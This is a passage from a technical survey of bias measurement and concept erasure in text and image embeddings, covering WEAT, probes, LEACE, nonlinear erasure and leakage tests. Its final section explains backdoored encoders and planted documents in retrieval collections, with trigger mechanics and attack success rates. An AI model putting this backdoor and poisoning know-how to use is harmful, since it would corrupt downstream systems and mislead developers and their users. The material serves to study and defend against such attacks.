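The same model can also look stereotyped or the reverse of stereotyped depending on which vector the researcher takes. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) ran the career and family test on a version of BERT in three ways. The effect size was −0.49 for single words, −0.74 for the vectors of whole sentences, and +0.67 for the vector of the tested word inside its sentence. For a dense retriever, the relevant vector is the one the index stores, which usually represents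 a whole passage.

### Directions and probes

Another approach is to find a direction in the space that represents gender and measure each word's position along it. Schröder and colleagues show that WEAT's word score already does something similar:

$$s(w)=\cos(w,m)\cdot\lVert m\rVert$$

The vector $m$ is the average male attribute vector minus the average female one, with every attribute vector first scaled to length 1. The word score is therefore the cosine between the word's vector and this gender direction, multiplied by the length of $m$. Because this length differs between models, a score of 0.10 can be large in one encoder and small in another.

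Bolukbasi and colleagues instead computed the gender direction with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Schröder and colleagues constructed a case in which this method finds the wrong direction. Two male words are at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their female counterparts are at (1, −2) and (1, 2), respectively. The first number separates male from female in both pairs. The second number varies more, so principal component analysis gives its axis as the gender direction, even though the number falls from male to female in one pair and rises in the other. A word at (0, 1), which is equally close on average to the male and female words, then gets the highest possible bias score, while a word at (1, 0), which is closer to both female words, gets zero.

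Schröder and colleagues computed a separate gender direction in BERT from each of 25 word pairs and found that the directions were only weakly correlated. The principal component mainly reflected two unusual pairs. Reblitz-Richardson's moral directions were similarly unstable.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prefer to measure a word's gender association by the dot product of its vector and the gender direction, without dividing by the vector's length. For GloVe and word2vec, researchers can compare this measure with word counts in the training text to separate the association already in the text from what the training method added. Cosine scores alone don't allow this. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that word2vec doesn't, on average, make most words more gendered than they are in the text, but it does for stereotyped words such as "nurse".

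A single direction may also miss much of what a model encodes. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch version of BERT and used a linear classifier to find a gender direction. They measured where job words fell along this direction in short sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). Words for male-stereotyped jobs often stayed on the male side despite the word "she".

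The model may not have used the pronoun, or it may have encoded the plumber's gender along another direction. Klein and colleagues limit their conclusion to the direction they measured. They also cite Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), who argue that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions. Klein and colleagues' own finding, that it is spread over several coordinates, is weaker because a single direction can involve every coordinate.

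A probe chooses its direction automatically, to separate labelled examples as well as possible. A linear probe for gender estimates

$$P(\text{female}\mid h)=\sigma(v\cdot h+b)$$

where $h$ is the embedding, $v$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. High accuracy on new examples shows that the attribute is readable from the embedding. Low accuracy shows only that this kind of probe could not read it from these examples, and a more flexible classifier might succeed. Neither result shows whether an application uses the attribute.

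### Whether geometry predicts behaviour

By 2020, many researchers were using WEAT to judge whether they had made an embedding fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no research confirming that a better WEAT score leads to a fairer application, so they tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), using word2vec and fastText, which builds word vectors from pieces of words.

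They made embeddings more or less biased by removing stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text, or by moving the finished vectors closer together or further apart. They then used each embedding to train a coreference system, which works out whom a pronoun refers to (as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming"), and a hate-speech detector, which labels tweets. They measured application bias as the difference in accuracy between groups, such as sentences that fit a job stereotype and sentences that contradict it.

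WEAT had no relationship with application bias that held across all conditions. For coreference, the two had a moderate positive correlation in word2vec but none in fastText. For English hate-speech detection, WEAT's correlation with one accuracy measure was positive when the researchers moved the vectors and negative when they changed the training text. Spanish hate-speech detection showed no consistent relationship. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that developers should measure bias in the application itself.

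In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) objected that the two kinds of measure had tested different stereotypes. One of the WEAT lists compares mathematics with the arts, while the coreference test concerns jobs such as physician and secretary. They therefore took new word lists from the application tests and repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings. The table gives the range of correlations between WEAT and application bias across both kinds of word vector and three accuracy measures.

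| Application | WEAT with words from the application test | WEAT with standard lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

Katô and Miyao also tried a probe-based measure, which trains a classifier on the attribute words and applies it to the target words. Its correlation with coreference bias was lower, at 0.56 to 0.67 using the matched words.

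Matching the words clearly matters, but the experiment probably exaggerates how much. Katô and Miyao used expanded versions of the same lists to make the embeddings more or less biased. In the matched condition, they moved job words and gendered words closer together or further apart, then measured those words with WEAT and in the application. In the other condition, they moved and measured the words in the standard lists. The gap between correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore comes partly from which words they moved. A developer comparing two published encoders, which differ in many other ways, should not expect correlations of 0.9.

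The two papers are compatible. A coreference system has to link "she" to either "physician" or "secretary", so the closeness between a pronoun and a job directly affects its decision. A hate-speech detector reads the whole tweet, which can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. It learns from labelled examples how much each feature matters, so it can discount an existing association or pick up a new one. WEAT can predict bias when it measures the right words and the application uses their similarity fairly directly, but there is little reason to expect it to work otherwise.

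Even in the favourable case, a good score doesn't guarantee an unbiased downstream application. Katô and Miyao found that an embedding with a WEAT score of zero still led to a gap of about 0.1 F1 in coreference resolution.

Intrinsic scores should also predict bias well in dense retrieval, because the system ranks results directly by similarity. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested encoders that place images and text in the same space. In one experiment, they gave photographs of faces an intrinsic score based on their closeness to 25 very positive and 25 very negative words. For the extrinsic score, they retrieved the 500 words closest to each photograph from a list of about 20,000 and averaged how positive people had rated those words. Across 114 analyses of this general kind, the intrinsic and extrinsic scores had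 an average correlation of 0.83.

This supports the idea that the geometry is more predictive when it is used directly, but the two scores are almost bound to agree because both come from the same similarities. The correlation also compares photographs within a group, such as Black women, so it doesn't directly measure the gap between groups. Ghate and colleagues found that the correlation varied between groups and was weaker for underrepresented ones.

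Comparing encoders is harder still, because an encoder with a small similarity gap can have an unstable ranking, as Dutta's test with police reports showed. The number of places a document moves depends on how many other documents have similar scores, and WEAT leaves those documents out.

A strong association can have almost no effect on a separate decision that a system makes later. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight chat models to divide 100 points between levels of social status for Chilean surnames. Surnames associated with the elite received 6 to 62 more high-status points than common ones. The models then scored artificial applicants, who differed only in name, for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, but elite surnames made practically no difference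 to its decisions.

Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.20. That figure is very uncertain with so few models, and the associations came from prompts, not from vectors. A chat model can also learn to disregard a surname when it has other evidence about an applicant, but a ranking by cosine similarity has no later step where that could happen.

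### Changing one cue at a time

A counterfactual paired test measures the application's behaviour directly. The tester takes a document $d$, changes one identity cue to make $d'$, and scores both against the same query $q$. Over $n$ pairs, the average effect is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s(q_i,d_i')-s(q_i,d_i)\right]$$

A paired test changes only the wording of interest, so that change must have caused any difference in score. The method comes from field experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious résumés that differed in the applicant's name. Caliskan and colleagues wrote that associations in language can replicate the racial bias found in one such experiment, but they measured how close the names were to pleasant and unpleasant words, whereas the original researchers counted invitations to interview. A paired test of an encoder is closer to the original experiment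 because it measures which applicant's résumé ranks higher.

The average can be zero even if every score changes, as when half rise by 0.05 and half fall by 0.05. A tester should therefore also count how often altering a document moves it into or out of the results users see. For a realistic count, the altered document should replace the original in the real index, so that the two don't compete.

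Good controls matter as much as the pairs. Besides trivial edits, like those of Seshadri and colleagues, a tester needs a version without the cue, because comparing two groups can miss an effect they share. In Abdullah X's experiment, Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants with elite surnames 2.74 points lower than the same applicants without names, and applicants with common surnames 3.28 points lower. Comparing only the two surname groups would have shown a small difference and missed the larger penalty for having a name.

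A paired test measures only the effect of the cue that changed, so researchers learn little about names from swapping "he" for "she", or about dialect from swapping names. Moral and political outlooks are especially hard to test this way because no single word turns an appeal to loyalty into an appeal to fairness, and rewriting the argument usually changes its content too.

### What a null result means

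A WEAT score near zero is weak evidence that an encoder is neutral. Words with opposite biases may have cancelled out, the word lists may have missed the relevant words, or the application may use different vectors. A paired test that finds no significant difference is more relevant, but it may have been too small to detect one.

An equivalence test deals with this last problem. The researcher decides in advance the largest effect that would count as negligible, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Abdullah X set this limit at 0.10 standard deviations. Five of the eight models passed, meaning the data ruled out a larger effect. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano showed no significant preference for elite surnames, but their results were too imprecise to rule out one above the limit. Llama 4 Maverick showed a statistically significant preference of 0.095 standard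 deviations, just under the limit, but its margin of error extended past it. An ordinary significance test would have grouped the two GPT models with the five that passed.

The limit has to suit the application. In Dutta's experiment, the average racial differences in similarity were all below 0.10 standard deviations, yet the rankings still changed. A search developer should therefore set the limit on changes in search results, such as how often a document drops out of the top ten.

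If changing a cue, such as a first name, has no effect in any of $n$ independent searches, the true share of searches it affects could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level. If none of 300 searches is affected, the share could be 1%, or 10,000 searches a day for a service that handles a million. This limit holds only for the cue that the tester changed and for searches like those in the sample, so swapping male and female first names 300 times doesn't show whether surnames that signal caste affect the results.

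## Why removing an association is hard

When a test finds an unwanted association, the developer can try to delete it from the embeddings. Kim and colleagues offset a skew by fine-tuning the encoder in the opposite direction, but that balance is specific to one system. Deletion would be more general, because an application can't use gender if its embeddings contain no gender information. Concept erasure methods therefore change embeddings so that nobody can read a chosen attribute from them.

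### Subtracting a direction

The best-known early method is projection, which Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) and later researchers call hard debiasing. The method takes its gender direction from ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he". If $g$ is this direction, scaled to length 1, each word that should be neutral loses its component along $g$:

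$$w'=w-(w\cdot g)\,g$$

The new vector is perpendicular to $g$, and the method then rescales it to length 1. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", keep their gender. The method also makes every neutral word equally close to both words in each gendered pair.

This removes the gender direction completely but barely changes how close the neutral words are to each other. For two such words, the dot product before rescaling becomes

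$$w'\cdot v'=w\cdot v-(w\cdot g)(v\cdot g)$$

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine similarity of 0.60, and their components in the female direction are 0.20 and 0.25. Removing those components lowers the dot product by 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, to 0.55. Rescaling the vectors to unit length brings the similarity to 0.58, so the two words are still neighbours.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender information remains after projection. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words from the original embedding, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm divided the words into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original leanings 99.9% of the time before projection and 92.5% afterwards. A classifier trained on 1,000 strongly leaning words predicted the leanings of 4,000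 others with 98.25% accuracy before projection and 88.88% afterwards.

Gonen and Goldberg also tested a method that trains word vectors from scratch and pushes gender into one coordinate, which developers can then drop. Clustering still recovered 85.6% of the leanings, and the classifier 96.53%. With both methods, male names remained closer to career words and female names to family words. A developer who tested the vectors only with words such as "he" and "she" would have missed this.

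Some of the remaining clustering is harmless. "Football" and "footballer" both lean male, but they would be close together whoever played the game, as Bolukbasi and colleagues point out. They contrast this with "receptionist", which is closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because "receptionist" and "softball" lean female. Gonen and Goldberg's tests can't separate these two kinds of closeness. But a scoring model trained on biased hiring decisions could use either kind to favour men, much as the one in Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys's experiment did after they deleted names and pronouns.

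### Making the averages equal

A more ambitious goal is to block every linear predictor, not just one chosen direction. An embedding $X$ has linear guardedness for an attribute $Z$ if no linear predictor of $Z$ does better than a constant guess, whichever convex loss measures its errors. (Squared error and the logistic loss of most probes are both convex.) Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this is equivalent to a simple condition, that every group has the same average embedding:

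$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=1]=\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=0]$$

The proof in one direction is short. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average embedding. With a convex loss, replacing all the predictions for a group with their average can't increase the group's average loss. If the groups have the same average embedding, this replacement makes all the predictions the same, so a constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor.

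Many transformations make the averages equal, including one that replaces every embedding with zeros. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear transformation that does so with the smallest average squared change:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- Subtracting $\mathbb{E}[X]$ centres the embedding on the overall average.
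- $W$ "whitens" the result, which means rescaling the space so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated.
- $P$ keeps only the part that is linearly related to the attribute. For an attribute with two values, this part lies along a single direction.
- $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening.
- The formula then subtracts the result from the original embedding $x$.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.5. Only the first number differs between men and women on average. Ordinary projection sets the first number to zero, turning (0.8, 0.6) into (0, 0.6). LEACE replaces it with the best linear prediction from the second number, which is half the second number, giving (0.3, 0.6). Both methods make the averages for men and women equal, but LEACE changes the embeddings less, with an average squared change of 0.75 compared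 with 1 for projection.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT embeddings of short biographies, using a linear classifier that predicts each person's profession. They measured bias by how much the classifier's success rate for each profession differed between men and women. After erasure, this gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Most developers would train their classifier on the erased embeddings, so 0.158 is the more realistic figure.

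LEACE can also improve an application. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used it to remove information about each document's source, so that documents from different sources could be grouped by subject. On the paper's policy documents, erasure improved the grouping for every pair of sources and for all ten encoders tested, including MiniLM and E5. The unwanted attribute was known in advance, and every document had a label for it.

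### What equal averages leave behind

Consider four equally common embeddings. The attribute is A when the two numbers have the same sign and B when they have opposite signs.

| Embedding | Attribute | Similarity to a query at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | A | −1 |
| (1, −1) | B | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | B | 0 |

Both groups average (0, 0), so the embeddings are already linearly guarded and LEACE leaves them unchanged. But multiplying the two numbers reveals the attribute perfectly, and a small neural network can learn to do the same.

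The last column shows that even a search engine based on cosine similarity can favour one group. Both groups have an average similarity of zero to the query, but the top result belongs to group A. A query at (1, −1) would favour group B. Equal averages therefore don't guarantee both groups an equal chance of ranking first in a particular search.

Linear classifiers can also recover the attribute in two steps. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses a similar arrangement of four clusters. A linear classifier with four classes gives each class its own weights, such as (1, 1) for the top right and (−1, 1) for the top left, and chooses the class with the highest score, which identifies the embedding's quadrant. Each quadrant contains only one group, so a second classifier can then predict the attribute from the chosen class. Although each score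 is linear, the first step is nonlinear because it chooses the highest of the four.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if the first classifier has only two classes, its answers can't reveal more about a two-valued attribute than the embeddings do. Their proof assumes that the embeddings are protected against linear classifiers that give yes-or-no answers, a stricter condition than equal averages. The four points don't meet this condition, because a classifier that answers "A" when the two numbers add up to more than 1, and "B" otherwise, is right for three of the four.

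Ravfogel and colleagues also tested this on biographies, after using an earlier linear eraser to remove gender from BERT embeddings. Gender could be recovered almost perfectly from the outputs of classifiers with four to eight classes, but these classifiers had been trained to reveal gender, not to do a useful task. In a separate test with pairs of professions, ordinary profession classifiers leaked much less information about gender than classifiers trained to leak it. The worst case is therefore possible, but a developer who sorts documents into many categories won't necessarily encounter it.

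### When the attribute is associated with the task

Erasure can also conflict with the task itself. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved this in November for a two-valued task label $W$, such as whether someone is an engineer, and a two-valued attribute $Z$, such as gender. The strength of the association between them is

$$\beta=\Pr[W=1\mid Z=1]-\Pr[W=1\mid Z=0]$$

If 60% of the men in a collection of biographies are engineers and 20% of the women are, then $\beta$ = 0.4.

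Suppose a linear score computed from the embeddings averages $m_1$ for engineers and $m_0$ for everyone else, and these averages are the same for men and women. Someone who already knows whether a person is an engineer then learns nothing about gender from the average score. The average for a whole gender group is

$$\mathbb{E}[s\mid Z=z]=m_0+\Pr[W=1\mid Z=z]\,(m_1-m_0)$$

and subtracting the women's average from the men's gives

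$$\mathbb{E}[s\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[s\mid Z=0]=\beta\,(m_1-m_0)$$

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. So either $\beta=0$, meaning that the two groups contain the same share of engineers, or $m_1=m_0$, meaning that engineers and other people have the same average score. If gender and profession are associated and engineers still have a different average score from other people, then the average score must differ between men and women among engineers, among other people, or both.

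The next table, which assumes equal numbers of men and women, shows one way this can happen. Before erasure, the score averages 1 for engineers and 0 for others. Erasure gives men and women the same overall average but keeps engineers one point above non-engineers of the same gender.

| Group | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Male engineers | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Female engineers | 1.0 | 1.2 |
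| Other men | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Other women | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| All men | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| All women | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Because of the attempt to remove gender from the embeddings, an employer searching for engineers would tend to see the women first, even though the score previously treated male and female engineers equally.

Stronger erasure doesn't avoid the problem. He et al. also prove that if an embedding is independent of gender, no score computed from it, linear or nonlinear, can both carry information about profession and be independent of gender among people with the same profession. This is an embedding version of a known conflict between two definitions of fairness, one requiring equal results for whole groups and the other requiring equal results for people with the same true label. Developers have to choose between them whenever an attribute and a task are associated, and the right choice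 depends on the application.

### Tests on faces and chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested the theory on images, focusing on privacy rather than fairness. Their first dataset, CelebA, contains celebrity photographs labeled for attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. They used four image encoders to test 85 pairs of attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as sensitive.

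The study measured leakage with AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen image with the attribute a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the eraser, as the mathematics guarantees. On new images, linear probes scored 0.538 to 0.554, but small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903. When the attacker also knew the task label, the score among images with the same label was 0.860 to 0.900. LEACE left at least 91.5% of this leakage in place.

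The second dataset contains 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute is the presence of a chest tube, a sign that the patient has had treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one, so $\beta$ is about 0.77. The table gives AUROC values for RAD-DINO, an encoder made for chest X-rays. The last column shows results for a version of LEACE that He and colleagues designed for this problem.

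| Measure | Original embeddings | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

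LEACE made the linear classifier much less useful, but the strongest attacker could still detect the tube. The loss followed the pattern in the engineer example. Before erasure, the classifier was better at detecting collapsed lungs in patients with a tube than in those without one. Afterwards, it was worse at detecting them in patients with a tube, because the erasure had lowered those patients' scores.

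These embeddings would have passed an ordinary audit. A linear probe scored 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. An attacker with only the erased embeddings scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so the embeddings seemed to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. The remaining leakage appeared only when He and colleagues compared patients with the same diagnosis.

Task-conditional LEACE makes the average embeddings of the two attribute groups equal within each task label and leaves the difference due to the task. It cut the linear classifier's loss by 76% and leaked about as much to the best attacker as LEACE did. On CelebA, it helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly associated, and the planned test across all 85 pairs did not confirm an improvement.

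Another existing method made the leakage worse. It estimates the average difference between the embeddings of patients with and without a tube, then subtracts it according to each patient's known status. Part of this difference comes from the diagnosis, so the subtraction pushes apart patients who have the same diagnosis but differ in whether they have a tube. Among such patients, a neural network's AUROC for detecting tubes was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with the original embeddings, depending on the encoder.

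These experiments don't show how large the effects would be for text encoders, although the proof applies to any embedding. The medical result also depends on one pair of attributes and very few patients who had a tube but no collapsed lung. For text, *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) measured leakage among examples with the same task label, using datasets including Jigsaw, a collection of online comments. Its method often left less leakage than standard erasers did, but the paper does not claim complete removal.

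Task-conditional erasure is poorly suited to a general-purpose encoder. It needs labels for both the attribute and the task, but the publisher doesn't know whether a developer will use the encoder to find engineers, rank news articles or moderate comments. Each developer would have to fit a separate eraser for each task.

### Erasing nonlinear information

Two methods published in 2026 try to make embeddings independent of an attribute, so that even a neural network can't read it. Both use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures nonlinear as well as linear dependence. For a sample of $n$ embeddings, a standard estimate is

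$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\text{trace}(KHLH)$$

$K$ is a table of similarities between every pair of embeddings, $L$ is the corresponding table for their attribute values, and $H$ subtracts averages. The result is high if people with the same attribute value tend to have similar embeddings. With suitable similarity functions and unlimited data, it is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are independent.

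Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, reduce this measure gradually. Their method, Obliviator, repeats two steps:

1. Train a small network to make the embeddings less dependent on the attribute but keep them dependent on the original embeddings, and on the task labels if the developer has them.
2. Rearrange the network's output to make the information worth keeping easier to find, without making the attribute easier to find, and pass the result to the next round.

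They tested it on biographies, with gender as the attribute, and on tweets, with race as the attribute. The accuracy of their neural-network probes fell to about that of always guessing the larger group. With the best earlier methods, probe accuracy remained 8 to 14 percentage points above that level.

This protection reduces accuracy on the task. The loss was smaller when Obliviator had task labels and when the embeddings came from more capable language models, such as DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. It was larger when race and sentiment were strongly associated in the sample. From the DeepSeek results, Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a link in the real world.

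Some of the loss in accuracy comes from the data. If an embedding is independent of gender, any classifier that uses it must label the same share of men and women as engineers. If 60% of men and 20% of women are engineers, as in the example, a classifier that labels 40% of each group must be wrong about at least 20% of the men and 20% of the women. Any other share raises the minimum error for at least one group, and the two minimums always add up to at least 40 percentage points. A better language model can reduce the loss to this limit but not below it.

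Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published a simpler method in October. An encoder network turns the original embedding $x$ into an erased embedding $z$, and a decoder tries to reconstruct $x$ from $z$ and the attribute $c$. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, $z$ doesn't need to contain it. Training minimises

$$L=\text{average of }\lVert x-\text{decoder}(z,c)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\text{HSIC}(z,c)$$

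The first term preserves information, the second removes the attribute, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

On the biographies, this method used no profession labels but still kept more information about profession than Obliviator did at similar levels of gender leakage. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without those labels.

| Source of the embeddings | Accuracy of predicting gender | Profession accuracy, new method | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
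|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

For BERT, about 56% is close to chance. The original BERT embeddings gave 79.3% profession accuracy in the LEACE experiment, so the new method seems to lose roughly five points, although the two experiments may not be exactly comparable. The Llama result has noticeably more gender leakage than the others.

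The method also has a mathematical guarantee, but only under ideal conditions. If $Z$ is independent of $C$, then

$$I(X;Z)=H(X\mid C)-H(X\mid Z,C)$$

Here $I$ is the information that two variables share, and $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about a variable. Perfect reconstruction means the erased embedding and the attribute together determine $X$, so the last term is zero. The erased embedding then keeps $H(X\mid C)$, the most that any completely independent embedding can keep. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) also shows this limit.

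Under this limit, perfect erasure could in theory remove as little as one bit of information if the original embedding fully determines an evenly split, two-valued attribute. But $I(X;Z)$ doesn't measure whether similar texts remain close together. A reversible scrambling of the embeddings would lose no information but would make them useless for a search engine. The experiments with Obliviator and the October method tested classifiers, not search, so they don't show how either method would affect a dense retriever.

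The guarantee also doesn't cover the trained network. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training on a finite sample may not achieve perfect reconstruction or independence. Their theory assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, which is false for gender and profession. In their simulations, small departures from this assumption did little damage. They warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee" and can create a false sense of protection.

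Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can make an attribute unrecoverable by any nonlinear model without damaging the embedding, unless the developer knows in detail how the data were generated. They suggest that, in the worst case, an embedding could contain an attribute in encrypted form. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an embedding, but someone who wanted to hide an association might.

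### The attribute needs a name and labels

These methods all require someone to choose the attribute first, so none of them can search an encoder for unwanted associations and remove whatever it finds. Hard debiasing needs pairs of gendered words and a list of words that should be neutral. LEACE, Obliviator and the October method need examples labeled for the attribute.

Labels can be a poor substitute for the attribute itself. Simai and colleagues point out that the race labels in the tweet datasets are guesses based on dialect. Nobody asked the writers their race. Erasing what an embedding encodes about these labels removes the matching signs of dialect, but other signs of race, such as names or places, may remain.

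The number of labelled examples also matters, because LEACE makes the group averages equal only on the data used to fit it. He and colleagues estimate that, on new data, the squared difference left between the averages grows with $d/n$, where $d$ is the length of the embedding and $n$ is the number of labelled examples. By this estimate, a 4,096-number embedding needs more than five times as many examples as a 768-number one for the same precision. Labels for a small minority are especially scarce. In the chest X-ray study, the eraser had only about 100 examples of patients with a tube but no collapsed lung.

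Moral and political outlooks are harder to label than gender. Reblitz-Richardson estimated directions for the same moral concern in language models from two different sets of sentences, and the cosine similarity between the two directions was at most 0.21. At that similarity, projecting out one direction would shorten the other by only about 2%, so a developer could erase "loyalty" as one set of sentences defines it and leave almost all of the loyalty direction estimated from the other.

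An association that nobody has thought of, such as one involving caste, cannot be removed, because nobody will have labelled examples of it.

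## Distortions planted on purpose

Most developers use an encoder that somebody else trained, so a dishonest publisher can distort their applications by releasing a distorted encoder that scores well on public benchmarks. Developers then adopt it because of those scores. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes two possible attackers: the organisation that trained the encoder, and a third party that downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it. Neither needs to see a developer's data or interfere with the training of anything built on the encoder.

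### Who needs access to what

The publisher of an embedding model can plant a backdoor, which takes effect only when the input contains a trigger, or a skew that affects ordinary inputs. Someone with no access to the model can still plant documents in the collection it is used to search.

| Distortion | What the attacker has to control | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | The encoder's weights or training, and usually some way of getting the trigger into an input | Only when the trigger appears |
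| Untriggered skew | The encoder's weights or training | On any input about the chosen subject |
| Planted documents | A small part of the document collection | When a search finds them |

*Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a 2026 survey of attacks on retrieval-augmented generation, calls the document collection "a particularly exposed attack surface". Attackers may want wrong answers, unfair answers or private information. *Bias Amplification in RAG* (2025) studies planted documents that make a language model's answers more biased. Such attacks don't require tampering with the encoder. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) tests planted items against databases built with the ordinary encoders Contriever, BGE and GTE.

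How easily an outsider can plant a document depends on the collection. Anyone can post code on a public site, and a coding assistant may later copy that code into its collection. But as Xu, Hua and Xiao note in *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), an attacker can often read but not change a curated collection, such as a company's technical documentation. An altered encoder avoids this obstacle by changing how the system ranks documents already in the collection.

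### How a backdoored encoder works

Let $f$ be a clean encoder and $f^{*}$ a backdoored version of it. For an ordinary input $x$, and the same input with the trigger added, $x_t$, the attacker wants

$$f^{*}(x)\approx f(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f^{*}(x_t)\approx v$$

where $v$ is a place in the embedding space that the attacker has chosen. Ordinary inputs keep their places, so applications work normally. Triggered inputs all move to $v$, whatever they are about.

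Suppose an encoder produces two numbers for each text. One developer builds a spam filter that flags a text if the first number is above 0.5. Another builds a tool for product reviews that counts a text as positive if the second number is above zero. If an attacker makes the encoder map every text containing a trigger to (−0.8, 0.6), the spam filter lets all those texts through and the review tool counts them all as positive. The attacker has never seen either application, and both developers trained their classifiers honestly.

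Jia and colleagues showed this with image encoders. In the tests below, the attacker wanted a ten-category classifier to label every photograph containing the trigger as a truck. CLIP, OpenAI's encoder for images and text, can classify photographs without further training by comparing each one with a written description of every category.

| Encoder | Triggered photos labelled "truck", clean encoder | Same, backdoored encoder | Accuracy on ordinary photos, clean | Same, backdoored |
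|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small research encoder | 10.38% | 99.73% | 76.14% | 76.18% |
| Google's ImageNet encoder | 10.24% | 99.99% | 95.66% | 95.68% |
| CLIP with a trained classifier | 10.00% | 99.81% | 97.09% | 96.69% |
| CLIP with written descriptions | 10.08% | 99.96% | 94.60% | 92.80% |

The backdoor almost always worked, and in the first three rows it changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than half a percentage point. The loss of 1.8 points in the last row is larger, but a developer would notice it only by comparing the altered encoder with the original. The attacker had to choose the target category in advance.

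### Backdoors in text models

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, removed the attacker's need to know the task. The attacker links a trigger to an arbitrary point in the embedding space. The developer's classifier determines which label that point gets, so the attacker can't choose it, but can plant several triggers that lead to different points. Together, the triggers reached an average of 95% of the categories in a four-category news test and 67.8% in a test with nine categories.

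The same approach disrupted a system that picks out names of people, places and organisations, cutting its accuracy on those names from 98.47% to zero. The effect was weaker in long texts. In one set of tests, changing the label took an average of 1.3 copies of the trigger in product reviews and about six in emails, which were about nine times as long.

Further training by the developer can weaken a backdoor without reliably removing it. Shen and colleagues tested a backdoored model that another team had put on Hugging Face. After they trained it for a new task, one of its six triggers still worked 98.7% of the time, but the other five worked only 6.5% to 29.8%. The triggers in Shen and colleagues' own model worked 78.3% of the time on average.

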